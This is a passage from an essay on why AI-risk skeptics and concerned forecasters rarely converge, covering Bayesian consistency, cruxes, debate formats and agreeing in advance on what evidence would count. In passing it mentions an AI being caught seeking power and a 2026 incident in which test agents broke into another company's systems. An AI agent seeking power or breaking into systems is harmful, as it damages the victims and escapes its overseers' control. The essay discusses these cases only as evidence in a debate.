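Suppose a skeptic gives the catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance and the finding a 10 percent chance. Then his estimate after the finding can't be more than 0.12 / 0.10, or 1.2 percent. If he insists it would jump to 20 percent, then either he must give the finding at most a 0.6 percent chance or his present estimate is too low. It is useful to ask a skeptic for these numbers, because people often say "I'd worry if I saw it happen" without checking whether their estimates are consistent.

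Suppose a concerned person gives the catastrophe a 20 percent chance and the finding an even chance. If she would lower her estimate to 10 percent without the finding, she has to raise it to 30 percent with it. If METR then makes the finding, both will become more worried, but the gap between their estimates will grow from about 20 percentage points to nearly 29. The skeptic might still feel he has moved a long way, since his estimate has risen tenfold.

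The groups also tended to have different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go. Skeptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies, or whether an AI would be caught seeking power in a harmful way. Each group could spend years investigating its own main question without finding anything that would change the other's mind.

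Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Relying on peers is sensible if they are looking at new evidence. But if everyone is waiting for everyone else, nobody will change their mind, much as the ten silent researchers each took the others' silence as a sign that an argument had failed.

### What helps

People usually recommend written exchanges over stage debates. Pinker reasonably objects that stage debates reward zingers, and a skeptical commenter on the Munk Debate found the arguments on both sides shallow. Writing gives people time to look things up, quote each other accurately and answer the best objection instead of the latest one. But no experiment described here compared the two formats directly, and a lot of careful writing in the tournament produced hardly any convergence. Writing probably improves the arguments without making agreement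 much more likely. Several commenters mentioned that stage debates also show the public that the question is open to argument.

Restating the other side's view before criticizing it prevents mistakes like Hutchins's false quotation. It doesn't seem to persuade anyone by itself, since the groups in the collaboration did it well and still disagreed. It may even backfire if people imagine being the opponent. In a 2019 paper on perspective taking and self-persuasion, Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker found that people who came up with arguments for the opposing view became less open to it if they first imagined themselves as a particular person who held it, because that person's values put them off. So it may be better to restate only the argument. The opponent should then check the restatement, since the skeptics in the collaboration didn't notice what they had left out of theirs.

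Having both sides agree in advance on what would change their minds has the best record, at least when they can run the experiment they agree on. Believers and skeptics jointly designed the 2023 repeat of Daryl Bem's experiment on sensing future events, so neither side could easily blame the design when the effect failed to appear. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity, but people can agree beforehand on how to interpret smaller events. Kaplan and Bourgon drew opposite lessons from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and both explained it after the fact. They would have found it harder to adjust their interpretations if they had written down in June what each would conclude from test agents breaking into another company's systems.

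Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers by 2030. One group may prove mostly right about AI in 2030, but it will still have to persuade the others that this makes it more reliable about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute lists whether it does as an open question, which would be easier to settle before anyone knows which group the answer will favor.
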